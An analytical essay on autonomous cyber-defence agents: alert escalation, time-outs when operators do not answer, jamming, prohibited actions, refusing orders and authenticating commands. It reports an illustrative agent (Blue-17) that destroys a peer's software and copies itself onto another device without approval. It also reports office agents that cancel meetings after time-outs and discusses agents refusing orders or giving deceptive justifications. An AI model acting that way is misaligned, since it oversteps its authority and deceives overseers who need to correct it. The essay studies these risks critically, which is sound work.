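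The best wording for an alert depends on who reads it. *AnoMili* (Levy, Maman and colleagues, 2022) presents a detection system for MIL-STD-1553, a data network used in military aircraft such as the F-16 and F-35. The system gives the pilot a plain-language description of which device is compromised and what happened, for example that a false location message followed a firing command. For some alerts, it also lists the technical features that contributed most, such as a message's length or source address. A pilot can act on the description, but an analyst needs the technical features to check whether the alert is right. On a poor link, an agent could send the description and keep the technical details on board until someone asks for them.

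### Checking the agent that sends the report

AICA agents must also supply, on request, data on their own trustworthiness, because a report is of little use if malware controls the agent that sent it. Kott later required this only "when conditions permit", and added that the data should help the controller measure the agent's effectiveness and decide whether it needs an update.

Attestation can supply some of this evidence. A security chip measures the computer's software at start-up and stores cryptographic fingerprints of it, which a controller can compare with the expected values. But Kott and colleagues acknowledge that the chip measures software only at start-up. If malware took over the agent later, the fingerprints would still match. The researchers call for new ways to check software while it runs.

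Even an intact agent can pass on false information if malware controls what it observes. To guard against this, the command node can compare reports from different agents and score each agent's reliability from its past behaviour. If the agent in the vehicle management system reports nothing unusual but two others report that the vehicle management computer is scanning them, the command node has reason to investigate. It could not make this comparison if a master agent merged everything into one report. Agreement among the agents is weaker evidence that their reports are true if the malware may have reached them all.

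### Why most alerts are false

Even a sound agent with a good detector can send mostly false alerts. Suppose that one check in 10,000 involves a real intrusion. The detector catches 99 per cent of intrusions, and raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of harmless checks. A million checks then include 100 intrusions, which produce 99 true alerts. The other 999,900 checks produce about 1,000 false ones. The probability that an alert is real is

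99 / (99 + 1,000) ≈ 9%.

People tend to expect a much higher figure because they overlook how rare intrusions are, an error known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrated this error with a small computer network that logged a million entries a day, 20 of them from intrusions. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that caught every intrusion could raise only about one false alarm per 100,000 entries. At one per 1,000, only about 2 per cent of alarms would be real. He believed that security staff would quickly learn to ignore every alarm if so many were false.

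The 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate in the calculation is optimistic compared with published research. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) reviewed detectors that look for unusual behaviour rather than known signatures. He found that most raised false alarms at a rate of about 1 in 100, with rare exceptions near 1 in 1,000. At 1 in 100, only about 1 per cent of the alerts in the example would be real. Erbacher also calculated that a large network with 2.5 terabytes of incoming data a day and a false-alarm rate of 0.37 per cent would need about 37,000 analysts on each shift to examine every false alarm, if each analyst handled 12 alerts an hour. A single vehicle produces far less data, but a command node may be monitoring many vehicles.

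Military platforms may be easier to monitor than office networks, because much of their internal traffic is regular. On the aircraft network that Levy and colleagues studied, designers fix the order and timing of messages in advance. The part of their system that checks each message against the preceding ones caught every attack in the test data with no false alarms. Another part, which detects unauthorised devices, raised no false alarms on 3,000 signals recorded with only legitimate devices connected. But even if those signals were independent, that result can't rule out a true false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the rate in the example above. The tests also took place on laboratory testbeds, not on aircraft in service. The parked vehicle uses the same protocols as ordinary computer networks, so its traffic may be harder to predict.

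### Which alerts to escalate

If the agents in the example escalated every alert, about ten out of every eleven would waste an operator's time. Under emission control, sending each of those ten would also risk revealing the vehicle's position for no benefit. De Lucia and colleagues expect soldiers to need only a small share of the alerts that agents produce, but they also suggest that an agent could defer to a human analyst when its confidence is low to moderate. That rule would not filter out many alerts, because nearly every isolated alert has low confidence.

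An agent can still act on an alert when its confidence is low. A 9 per cent probability of malware justifies removing a program only where the malware could do far more harm than a mistaken removal. But locking a file or warning another agent usually does little harm if the alert is false, so the agent can do either without asking.

A second alert can raise the probability of an intrusion from 9 to about 99 per cent if its detector is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first alert's. This supports the way the communications agent in the parked vehicle acted after trouble in two other systems. But a harmless cause, such as a hurried software update, can set off both alerts. If a cause that produced one false alarm has a 10 per cent chance of producing the other, the probability rises only to about 50 per cent, the figure in the sample alert. The agent or the command node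 therefore has to consider whether the alerts share a cause as well as how many there are.

Information from outside the vehicle can matter as much as a second alert. Suppose technicians find malware in the test equipment, and the command node estimates that one check in 100 on this vehicle now involves a real intrusion. The same single alert would then be about 91 per cent likely to be real, but an agent with no link would still put the probability at 9 per cent. A command node should therefore send such findings to its agents as soon as it can, as well as collecting their reports.

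Alerts are most worth escalating when the possible harm is serious and a person could supply information that the agent lacks. The changed file in the battle management system qualifies, because the maintenance log might show whether a technician made the change, but known malware that the agent has already quarantined does not. Erbacher also suggests removing duplicate alerts, and cites a survey of executives at large companies in which 64 per cent of alerts were redundant. The agent can log the remaining alerts and report their number in its next routine report, so the command node could still detect a rise in their frequency, as it did with the parked vehicle.

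## Asking for a decision: how long to wait and when to act

An agent that has escalated an alert must still decide how long to wait for an answer, and what to do if none comes. An appendix to the AICA report, "Twenty-Eight Seconds in the Life of an AICA", reprints a scenario by De Lucia and colleagues that follows one cyber-defence agent through both decisions.

### Twenty-eight seconds

Blue-17 is a cyber-defence agent that guards one device on a battlefield network, such as an Android phone. Two other agents, Blue-19 and Blue-23, guard neighbouring devices, and a command node directs all three when it can reach them. The enemy has planted malware called Red-35 on Blue-17's device and is disrupting the network's communications.

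| Seconds from start | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Red-35 gets onto the device, and Blue-17 does not notice |
| 0.2 | Blue-17 detects suspicious activity and predicts that the device is probably compromised |
| 0.22 | Blue-17 asks the command node for instructions |
| 3 | The command node has not replied, so Blue-17 asks Blue-19 and Blue-23 what they recommend |
| 5 | Both peers receive the question |
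| 10 | The time-out expires without a reply |
| 12 | Blue-17 isolates Red-35 and blocks or redirects its communications |
| 23 | A reply arrives from Blue-23, and Blue-17 judges it invalid |
| 28 | Blue-17 quarantines or destroys Blue-23's software |
| 28.3 | Blue-17 installs a copy of itself on Blue-23's device |

De Lucia and colleagues warn that these times only illustrate the sequence and do not represent the speed of any real hardware or software, so the ten seconds is not a recommended time-out. The order of the steps matters more. Blue-17 consults the command node and two peers before it acts against the malware, but it consults no one before it acts against a friendly agent.

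The first action is mild. Blue-17 is not sure that Red-35 is hostile, so it moves the program into a honeypot, a decoy environment where it can watch what the program does and from which it can release it if it proves harmless. The second action, destroying Blue-23, is drastic and rests on weaker evidence. Blue-17 concludes from an invalid signature on Blue-23's reply that Blue-23 may be compromised, then acts as if this were certain. But someone could have altered the reply on its way or forged it, so an enemy could have made Blue-17 destroy a healthy defender with a single bad message.

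The attack on Blue-23 also breaks the rule by which Kott and colleagues confine an agent's destructive actions to its own computer.

### Which steps needed a person

An agent can send a question to the command node without approval, unless emission control makes the transmission itself dangerous. It could also isolate Red-35 without approval, provided the device can do its job without that program. But a human should have had to approve replacing Blue-23, because that destroys software on someone else's device and, if Blue-17 is the compromised agent, hands the device to the enemy.

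De Lucia and colleagues describe the situation as extremely serious, and they have a case for acting quickly, because a captured defender has privileged access to its device and other agents trust it. But Blue-17 could have removed much of the danger by taking a milder step, which was to stop trusting Blue-23's messages and tell the other agents to do the same. De Lucia and colleagues also recognise the risk of agents that copy themselves, and mention the Morris worm and Stuxnet, two programs that spread further than intended. As one safeguard, they suggest requiring the consent of several nodes before an agent moves to a new device, but Blue-17 obtains no such consent in the scenario.

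Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, make a similar distinction for cyber-defence agents in civilian security centres. An agent may take an action alone if it can undo it within a set time. High-impact actions need authorisation in advance and a review afterwards, and the most sensitive need approval from two people. If a test of the undo procedure fails or takes too long, the agent loses its authority to act alone until a new test succeeds. Under these rules, Blue-17 could isolate Red-35 but could not replace Blue-23 on its own initiative.

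Kang and colleagues worked through two invented incidents and did not test a running system. One shows that even reversible actions can do harm. An agent notices a server renaming files in bulk, mistakes a large data migration that staff had approved for ransomware, and cuts the server off. The agent can restore the connection, but customers have already lost a service. Interrupting an aircraft's autopilot in the same way could be fatal.

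### Asking as a strategy

Research on adjustable autonomy examines when a machine should hand a decision to a person and when it should take the decision back. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, criticised earlier methods because the agent chose only once, either to act alone or to hand over the decision and wait. De Lucia and colleagues suggest that an agent should defer when its confidence is low to moderate, but this leaves the same gap because it does not specify when the agent should stop waiting.

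Scerri and colleagues proposed that the agent plan a whole sequence, called a transfer-of-control strategy. Under the strategy H(5)A, for example, the agent asks the human, waits up to five minutes, and decides for itself if no answer comes. Blue-17 follows a longer strategy, in which the decision goes first to the command node, then to the peers, and finally to Blue-17 itself.

Their model compares strategies using four inputs:

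- the expected quality of each party's decision, which takes into account how likely a mistake is and how much it would cost
- the probability that each party will have answered by a given time
- the cost of leaving the decision unmade, which normally grows until some deadline after which further delay does no more harm
- the price and effect of any action that buys time, such as postponing a meeting.

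Let *Q*(*t*) be the value of the human's decision at time *t*, *q*(*t*) the value of the agent's, and *W*(*t*) the cost of having waited that long. Let *r*(*t*) be the probability density of a reply at time *t*, and *R*(*T*) the probability that a reply has arrived by time *T*. The expected value of asking the human until time *T*, and then acting, is

EU(*T*) = ∫₀ᵀ *r*(*t*) [*Q*(*t*) − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + [1 − *R*(*T*)] × [*q*(*T*) − *W*(*T*)].

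The integral covers the cases in which the human answers in time. The second term covers the cases in which the agent has to decide for itself, after incurring the full penalty for waiting.

Scerri and colleagues proved that no single strategy is best in all circumstances. The agent should take the decision back if, at some moment, the expected harm from waiting further exceeds the advantage of the human's judgement. But if the harm grows at a steady rate and a reply is always equally likely to come in the next moment, an agent that was right to ask should wait indefinitely, because the expected harm from waiting further stays the same.

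The model assumes that the agent consults one party at a time. Blue-17 also consults them one at a time, but it could listen for the command node while it consults its peers.

### A fixed time-out in an office

Scerri and colleagues developed the model after a simpler method had failed in daily use. They had built a system called Electric Elves at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. It gave each member of a research group a software agent called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, ordered meals and found people to give presentations. Each agent learned from its user's past answers which decisions to take alone and which to hand over to the user.

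At first, a Friday that had handed a decision to its user waited indefinitely for an answer. Colleagues sat in meeting rooms while an agent waited for a user who never answered. The researchers then set a limit of five minutes, after which the agent decided for itself. This helped, but when the agents ran around the clock, one wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting after a time-out forced it to decide. Another, also after a time-out, volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give.

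Two other failures had different causes. An agent cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples. Another agent postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. Each postponement followed a rule the agent had correctly learned, but the rule did not account for the nuisance to everyone else.

Five minutes could not suit every decision, partly because reply times varied so much. Users took five minutes on average to answer a message on their office computer, an hour on a handheld device, and about two days to decide whether to give a presentation. If reply times follow an exponential distribution, as the researchers assumed in their calculations, about 63 per cent of answers from the office computer would arrive within five minutes, but only 8 per cent from the handheld and fewer than one in 500 for presentations. In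 the last two cases, the agent would usually have decided alone.

In the model, a five-minute limit on waiting for the user's decision works well when the agent would decide about as well as the user, but very badly when the user's decision is worth ten times as much as the agent's.

The researchers replaced the fixed limit with a planner that chose a strategy for each situation, and barred it from postponing the same meeting more than three times. Ten people used the system in the second half of 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. Scerri and colleagues report that its decisions were consistently sensible, but they were judging a system that served their own group. An office is also an easy place to test a time-out, because nobody there was trying to block the replies.

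### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a cyber-defence agent suspects a program and asks the command node what to do. The operator's decision is worth 10 and the agent's own is worth 6. Each second of waiting reduces either value by 0.3. The link works with probability 0.7. When it works, reply times are exponentially distributed with a mean of 5 seconds, so a reply that has not yet arrived comes at a constant rate of 0.2 per second.

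If the agent knew that the link was working, it would need no time-out. Each second of waiting would gain 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, since the operator's decision is worth 4 more than the agent's, and would lose only 0.3. Scerri and colleagues found that the agent should wait indefinitely in this case.

But the agent does not know, and a dead link also produces silence. Each silent second therefore makes it less likely that the link works. After *t* seconds without a reply, Bayes' rule gives

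P(link works | silence) = 0.7e^(−0.2*t*) / (0.7e^(−0.2*t*) + 0.3).

Waiting pays as long as

P(link works | silence) × 0.2 × 4 > 0.3,

that is, as long as the probability is above 0.375. It starts at 0.7 and falls to 0.375 after about 6.8 seconds, when the agent should act.

With that time-out, the formula gives the strategy a value of about 6.7, compared with 6 for acting at once. The gain is modest because an answer arrives in time in only about 52 per cent of cases. Any time-out between 4 and 10 seconds gives a value of at least 6.6, so the exact limit is not critical. If the time-out is longer than about 19 seconds, the agent would do better to act at once. The five-minute limit from the office would give a value of about −19.

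The best time-out depends heavily on how reliable the link is to begin with:

| Probability that the link works | Best time-out | Value of the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.375 or less | Act at once | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 seconds | 6.1 |
| 0.7 | 6.8 seconds | 6.7 |
| 0.9 | 13.5 seconds | 7.7 |
| 1 | None: keep waiting | 8.5 |

When the probability is below 0.375, the agent should not delay its decision. The loss from waiting exceeds the gain even in the first second, and the probability can only fall if no answer comes. The agent might still send its question, because a late answer could help it correct a mistake.

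The result is also sensitive to the other inputs. If each second of waiting lost 0.6 instead of 0.3, waiting would be better only if the link worked with a probability above 0.75, so at 0.7 the agent should act at once. The same would be true if the agent's own decision were worth 8 instead of 6. A designer who is unsure of either figure by that much cannot tell whether the agent should wait at all.

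### Holding actions

While an agent waits for a decision, it can often take a holding action that limits the damage from the delay and leaves the main decision open. An office agent could postpone a meeting until the user replies. A cyber-defence agent can freeze a suspect program or cut it off from the network, and an aircraft might circle.

Suppose the agent in the example can isolate the program for a one-off loss of 0.5, and that doing so reduces the loss from waiting from 0.3 to 0.05 a second. The best time-out rises to about 17.8 seconds, the chance of an answer in that time rises to 68 per cent, and the strategy is worth about 7.8 instead of 6.7. Isolation would be worth using as long as the one-off loss was less than about 1.6. This may be the best defence of what Blue-17 did to Red-35, but Blue-17 waited about ten seconds before isolating the malware. If isolation was safe enough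 to do without permission, Blue-17 could have done it before asking.

In one version of their model, Scerri and colleagues found that holding actions, which give a human more time to reply, help most when the chance of a reply is neither very low nor very high. The extra time is wasted if the human is unlikely to answer, and hardly needed if an answer is about to come anyway. Repeated holding actions can also add up, as they did with the meeting that moved almost 50 times. An agent that isolates one program after another may end up disabling the vehicle without deciding to, and an enemy could cause this with a series of false alarms. Designers should therefore limit the total effect of holding actions as well as the effect of each one.

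An agent can also use the wait to look for the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models office agents that lack a piece of information and share one human, who is available only some of the time. An agent may ask the human, search its records, or do work that does not depend on the answer. It may keep searching after asking, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. Each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed, so at some point the agent should stop searching.

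In one of their examples, the human is available half the time, and each period of delay carries a penalty of 1. If the penalty for interrupting the human is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once. If it is 8, the agent should ask only after three searches have failed, and if it is 60, after six. Under emission control, the risk of revealing the platform's position would serve as the penalty for interrupting. An agent that must break radio silence to ask should therefore check more of its own logs first than one that can transmit freely.

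Wang and colleagues also proved that an agent with other useful work may do better to ask earlier, because the answer can arrive while it works. Several agents cannot simply rank each question on its own, because the best question to answer first may depend on which others are waiting. In simulated cases with three or four tasks, their method for coordinating the questions reduced costs by 18 to 31 per cent on average compared with three common rules. But they assume that agents never have to act without an answer, and that the human's availability in one period does not depend on the period before. The second assumption fails when, for example, a jammer stays on for ten minutes.

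### Where the numbers would come from

The time-out in the worked example depends on at least five figures, and an agent on a battlefield would have poor estimates of most of them. The operator's decision might be worth much less than 10 if the operator is exhausted or does not understand the alert. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) still lists choosing between acting, asking and waiting, while allowing for delayed responses, as a challenge for AI agents. It traces the problem to research on adjustable autonomy and notes that escalation achieves nothing if the person lacks the time, context or expertise to answer.

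The chance of a timely reply is probably the easiest figure to measure. Kang and colleagues would estimate the chance that a qualified person can override an action within a set time, using records of how quickly staff acknowledged earlier requests and tests of whether the override channel works. A military unit could collect similar records in exercises, with and without simulated jamming. But records from quiet periods would be misleading, because in an attack on many vehicles at once, every agent would need a reply and the command node would reply more slowly.

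An agent could also learn the figures as it operates. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests an algorithm that learns which expert to consult while the experts' accuracy and availability change. The tasks include sorting news articles, which gives the algorithm many chances to learn. An agent that asks for help three times in a mission has very few chances. De Lucia and colleagues were already concerned that an agent might learn from jamming that asking is pointless.

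Some designs don't consider how likely a human is to answer. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a system that uses a score to choose between acting and escalating to a human. The score combines the quality of the agent's explanation, the strength of its evidence and its consistency with policy. An agent with a low score would escalate even if its link to the human had been down for an hour.

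Of these recent experiments, the one that comes closest to testing an intermittent link used a robot arm. In *TEAR*, Zhang, Liu and Li (2026) built a controller that runs on the robot and decides whether a remote human or the robot's own software should move the arm. It bases this choice on delay and lost messages on the link, and on whether the task seems to be going well. The researchers tested it with a simulated arm putting oranges on a plate and a real arm putting toy ducks on a plate, while they changed the quality of the link every 8 seconds.

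| | Success, simulation | Success, real arm | Average time, simulation | Average time, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control only | 90% | 100% | 15.3 s | 28.3 s |
| Robot's software only | 60% | 50% | 33.4 s | 59.5 s |
| Switching between them | 90% | 90% | 45.2 s | 63.7 s |

Switching nearly matched the human's success rate while using human control for only 20 to 27 per cent of the time. It was also the slowest method in both settings, which would matter a great deal against an intruder. Each success rate comes from only ten attempts, and people supervised the trials with the real arm and switched control by hand four times. In a separate test, the part that predicts when to switch caught only two of the seven moments when an expert had switched. The experiment is encouraging evidence that a machine can choose between itself and a distant human as a link fades, but it did not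 test what happens when an enemy controls the timing of the fade.

### When the enemy causes the silence

If an agent may act when it gets no answer, an enemy can trigger that action by blocking the link. In the worked example, an agent that puts the probability that the link works at 0.7 waits 6.8 seconds for an answer that cannot arrive. It ends up with a value of about 4, less than the 6 it would have had by acting at once. Isolating the program first would raise the 4 to about 4.6.

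The damage is greater if the enemy also supplies the evidence. The value of 6 for the agent's own decision is an average over ordinary cases, but an enemy can choose an unusual one. Suppose the enemy makes a harmless part of the autopilot look like malware and then jams the link for seven seconds. The agent asks for a decision, gets no reply and removes the part. The aircraft crashes even though every component worked as designed.

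Agents that control vehicles have the same weakness. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) notes that when a small drone loses its control link, it may hover, return to its starting point or make a forced landing, depending on how its autopilot is configured. Anyone who knows the setting can jam the link to trigger that response.

The most direct remedy is to keep the link working. *Resilient Control Loops in Autonomous Vehicles Under Adversarial Jamming* (2026) describes a small robot that recognises jamming from the radio signal and switches to a backup connection in 141 milliseconds on average, well within any time-out measured in seconds. It was tested against only one simple kind of jammer, and a more capable one might jam the backup too. In *FlyKites* (2025), a team of exploring robots forms a relay chain so that a robot in difficulty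 can reach the operator. In the worked example, raising the probability of a working link from 0.7 to 0.9 adds about 1 to the value of asking, so sending a relay would be worthwhile if doing so lost less value than that.

The agent can also use evidence other than silence to judge whether the link is working. If its receiver detects jamming, it can conclude at once that no answer is coming and stop waiting. With regular authenticated signals from the command node, the agent would know before it asked whether the link had been working. A platform under emission control could still receive these signals. Varying the time-out at random between 4 and 10 seconds would do very little harm, as the calculation showed, and would make the moment of action harder to predict, though it would not stop an enemy who can jam for a full minute.

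This leaves open what an agent may do when no one answers. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, proposes that a weapon lose permissions when its evidence or its communications link deteriorates. It would always keep a "degraded-mode floor", a minimum set of permitted actions. For example, it might lose permission to attack but still navigate, watch, track a target, relay data or go to a designated area. The weapon would lose permissions immediately but regain them only after the evidence had stayed good for some time. Otherwise, an enemy could restore them by briefly pausing its jamming. Zhang and colleagues use a similar precaution in their robot, which must wait after each switch before it can switch again.

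Oktenli acknowledges the objection that an enemy could jam continuously and be safe from attack. He replies that leaving the weapon with full authority would not defeat the jamming, and would treat uncertainty as permission to attack. The reply is persuasive for weapons, where the worst result of restraint is often a missed target. It is weaker for cyber defence, where the malware may already be on board and the enemy gains from every minute the agent does nothing. An enemy can exploit either kind of time-out, by provoking an agent that gains authority when time runs out or paralysing one that loses it. Designers have to ask which of these an enemy would prefer for each action, and a time-out should allow only actions that would still be tolerable if the enemy had chosen the moment.

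### Actions that no time-out should release

Holding actions usually pass that test, but irreversible actions often do not. The formula is a poor guide to irreversible actions because it uses average values. An action worth 10 in 99 cases out of 100 and −390 in the other has an average value of 6, the figure used in the worked example. The formula would recommend the same time-out for this action as for one that reliably yields 6, although a commander might accept only the second. The average is also meaningless if an enemy can cause the bad case at will.

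*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that if an agent consults a person only after doing something irreversible, the person has been notified but has no control.

Designers can instead prohibit some actions outright, whatever the calculation recommends. Scerri and colleagues let users of the office system do this. Some users barred their agents from moving meetings to lunchtime, and others barred them from acting alone in certain situations. The planner had to find the best strategy that broke none of the prohibitions. If every action in a situation was forbidden, the planner treated the situation as forbidden too and avoided any earlier step that might lead to it.

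That method relies on the agent being able to stay out of trouble, but an enemy can force it into a forbidden situation. Suppose an agent may not delete flight software and may not leave known malware running on the flight computer. If the malware infects the flight software, every choice breaks a rule. The rules for a military platform must therefore permit at least one action in every situation, even if, as here, the agent can only restrict the infected program and keep calling for help.

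*Designing for Doubt* (2026) recommends that policy determine which actions count as high-impact and attach that label to specific tools, instead of letting a language model judge from the wording of a request. For a cyber-defence agent, this might mean that the command for overwriting another device's software does not work without a human's authorisation. The time-out would then not have allowed Blue-17 to replace Blue-23, however long it had waited.

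Prohibitions can cause harm. If malware is steering an aircraft towards friendly troops, a rule against shutting down the steering computer could guarantee the worst outcome. Kang and colleagues allow exceptions, so that an agent might isolate a normally protected system if there are strong signs of ransomware and recent attestation of the software involved. An enemy can fake the signs of an attack, so the safety of the exception depends on the attestation.

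The orders people give to vehicles could include these choices as well. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes a hypothetical commander who tells an uncrewed ground vehicle to put concealment before speed, to report immediately if it becomes too exposed, and to send a recommendation if a detour adds more than 5 per cent to its travel time. The order specifies when the vehicle should ask, but sets no time-out or default action. The commander could add a sentence specifying whether the vehicle should stop, hide or carry on if the enemy is jamming the link when it becomes exposed.

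## Accepting or refusing orders and configuration changes

If an answer arrives before the time-out, the agent must decide whether to obey it. The answer may be an order for a single action, such as removing a program, or a configuration change, which alters settings, software, permissions or goals and so affects everything the agent does afterwards. A forged order could give the enemy control of the platform, but an agent that wrongly refuses a genuine order could continue doing damage that an operator is trying to stop.

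### The exchange between agent and command node

Kott and colleagues describe the exchange for a cyber-defence agent that has noticed a suspicious application. The application is running in a sandbox, an enclosed area that keeps it away from the rest of the computer. The agent asks the command node whether to kill it, delete it or do something else. Suppose the node sends back an authenticated order to uninstall it. The agent then:

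1. checks whether it can carry out the order, for example whether it has the necessary permissions
2. answers "will do", or "cannot do" with an explanation
3. makes a plan, which includes finding out what depends on the application and how to conceal the work
4. carries out the plan
5. reports success, or failure with an explanation.

If no reply comes, the agent decides for itself.

In this sequence the agent agrees to act before it checks the dependencies. On an aircraft, it might answer "will do" and then find that the radio needs the application. By then it could object only by reporting a failed action. Checking the dependencies first would delay the answer slightly, but the operator would learn of the objection while there was still time to change the order.

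After a "cannot do" reply, the operator also doesn't know what the agent could do instead. In the same design, agents negotiating with one another can accept a proposal, reject it or suggest an alternative. A counterproposal would be just as useful to an operator. The agent might reply that it cannot uninstall the application without losing the radio, but can block the application's access to the flight computer.

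The steps cover what to do when an authenticated reply arrives or when none arrives, but not when a reply fails authentication. Blue-17 responded to such a reply by destroying the apparent sender's software. It would be safer to log the message, discard it and keep listening until the time-out. A valid reply should also identify the question it answers. Otherwise an enemy could take a signed "yes" to one question and attach it to another.

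### Four grounds for refusal

An agent might refuse an order to uninstall an application because it cannot verify who sent the order, the sender has no authority to give it, the agent cannot carry it out, or the order breaks a standing rule.

An agent can refuse an order without undermining human authority if nothing proves who sent it, since there may be no authorised human behind it. The same is true if the sender is genuine but lacks authority, because people have already decided who may give which orders. The communications agent in the parked vehicle refused for this second reason when it blocked configuration changes that lacked recovery privileges. But either kind of refusal can shut out someone entitled to give the order, such as an operator who has lost a key or has taken over from a commander whose name is still on the aircraft's list of authorised senders. People therefore need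 to add successors to the list before departure.

An agent that answers "cannot do" to an order it is unable to carry out takes no decision away from the operator, who can choose a different order. For example, an agent may lack the permission it needs to uninstall an application. If it has permission but the application keeps the radio running, the agent is able to uninstall it but has a reason not to. Answering "cannot do" in that case would take a decision away from the operator, who may be willing to lose the radio.

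Refusals based on a standing rule are the most likely to displace human authority. If a commander has barred the removal of radio software and can lift the bar, the refusal only passes the decision to the right person. If nobody can lift it during the flight, the people who set the rule before take-off overrule people who now know more, so humans are still in charge, but possibly the wrong humans. The agent gains authority if it can interpret a vague rule as it likes or make its own rules. Kott and colleagues leave open whether, and how far, designers should let an agent change its own goals through learning, but they suggest building ethical and legal guidelines into the part of the agent that does this.

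An agent can also object without refusing. It could warn that an order will make the aircraft lose its radio, then comply once an authorised operator confirms it. This needs one more exchange of messages, which may not be possible if the platform is jammed or keeping radio silence.

### Robots that refuse orders

Robotics researchers have mostly studied refusal in machines that take spoken orders from a person nearby. *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) lists five conditions a robot should check before accepting an order: whether it knows how to do the task, whether it is physically able to, whether its other goals and the timing allow it, whether its social role obliges it to obey this person, and whether the task breaks any norm.

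The first two conditions concern ability, the fourth concerns the sender's authority and the fifth concerns standing rules. The third, timing and priority, is harder to classify, because a robot that postpones an order for a more important task is ranking its goals against the operator's. No condition covers the sender's identity. An aircraft that receives its orders by radio cannot take that identity for granted, although a robot in a laboratory usually can.

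Their robot combines obligation and permission in one rule:

obl(*α*, *φ*) ∧ ¬per(*α*, ¬*φ*) ⇒ goal(*α*, *φ*).

An agent adopts *φ* as a goal if it is obliged to do *φ* and nothing permits it to leave *φ* undone. A supervisor's wish creates an obligation, except for certain goals that only an administrator can order. The robot is permitted to leave undone anything unsafe, meaning anything that might harm an agent, including the robot itself.

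Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated the rule with a small humanoid robot standing at an edge. When a person told it to walk forward, its sonar detected the drop and it replied that it could not, because there was no support ahead. When the person repeated the order, the robot objected that walking forward was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it and gave the order again, and the robot walked forward.

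The robot was physically able to walk forward all along, so its first "cannot" meant "should not". The person's promise to catch it changed its response because the programmers had allowed for exceptions to the rule about falling, and the robot accepted the promise without checking that anyone was in a position to catch it. On a military platform, an enemy could exploit the same weakness to talk an agent out of a safety rule. An agent should therefore require at least as much proof for a statement that lifts a rule as for an order to break it.

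Briggs and Scheutz call their demonstrations a proof of concept. They wrote the robot's explanations by hand for particular cases and still planned to test whether people found its replies appropriate and helpful. In a later review, *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues argue that robots must be able to reject commands that violate norms and could cause harm, but they still describe the dialogues robots can manage as rudimentary.

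Aha and Coman, at the US Naval Research Laboratory, made a broader case for what they called AI rebellion, arguing that protest, objection and refusal can serve ethics and safety in machines as they do in people. *AI Rebel Agents* (Coman and Aha, 2018) also discusses an agent's ability to construct narratives that justify its rebellion "either sincerely or deceptively". Deception would be disastrous in the exchange that Kott and colleagues describe, because an operator who can't trust the explanation after "cannot do" can't tell whether the agent lacks permission or is disobeying.

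An agent's decision to refuse an order also depends on its information about the world, which an enemy may have supplied. Malware that fakes sensor readings can make it appear that there is a danger that justifies refusing. The robot's rule makes no exception for orders to stop, so the robot may carry on if stopping might harm someone. That would breach the Institute for National Strategic Studies' demand that commanders always be able to terminate an action.

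There is good reason to give an agent that controls weapons more freedom to refuse orders to attack than orders to stop. The commander can usually reconsider or use another weapon if the agent refuses to fire, though a missed interception may be irreversible. If the agent refuses to cease fire, there may be no other way to prevent the next attack.

### Proving who sent an order

The agent has to establish where an order came from before it can consider authority or rules. The command node signs the order with a secret key, and the agent checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed the order since the node signed it.

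The signature alone does not show when the node sent the order. An enemy could record a genuine order to shut down a radio and transmit it again the next day, which engineers call a replay. A timestamp exposes the replay if the agent's clock is right, but many platforms set their clocks by satellite navigation signals, which an enemy can also disturb. Numbering the orders avoids the need for a clock, because the agent accepts only orders numbered higher than the last one it received. But if an enemy blocks the original order and delivers it an hour later, the agent can still accept it because it has never seen that number. An expiry time in the order would let the agent reject the late order, but only if its clock is reliable.

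When the agent asks a question, it can include a random number and require the reply to repeat it, which proves that the reply is new without using a clock. This method does not work for orders the agent did not request, or on a platform that cannot send a question because it is under emission control. Kott and colleagues recommend standard protocols such as TLS, which also protects web traffic. TLS starts with messages in both directions, so a silent aircraft could not open a new session and would need each order to carry its own proof that it is valid.

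Somebody also has to distribute the keys and withdraw stolen ones. Kott and colleagues list three arrangements: one authority manages the keys for every agent, separate authorities each manage them for a small group of agents, or the agents generate keys themselves. A single authority is the simplest to run, but compromising it exposes every agent. Under any of these arrangements, an isolated platform may not receive word that a key has been stolen, and may keep accepting orders that use it long after every other platform has stopped.

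For simple devices, they mention giving each one *m* keys drawn at random from a pool of *S*. Two devices can then communicate securely if they happen to share a key, which has the probability

1 − C(*S* − *m*, *m*) / C(*S*, *m*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* keys from *a*. With 100 keys each from a pool of 10,000, the chance is about 64 per cent. An enemy who captures one device learns 1 per cent of the pool, and one who captures 50 learns about 40 per cent. Such a key is also weak proof of identity. In a force of 5,000 devices, about 50 would hold any given key, and any of them could have sent the message.

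A hardware root of trust is a security chip whose basic functions nobody can alter. It can keep a key where malware cannot copy it, but malware that controls the computer may not need a copy if it can get the chip to sign messages. Kott and colleagues therefore want only authorised components to have access to private keys.

Today's security chips offer attestation only at start-up, and this is weaker evidence about the command node than about the aircraft. An aircraft's computers probably restart before each flight, while a command node may run for weeks, so its last check could be far out of date. Kott and colleagues also want methods that can attest a large group of devices together and keep working when the network is disrupted.

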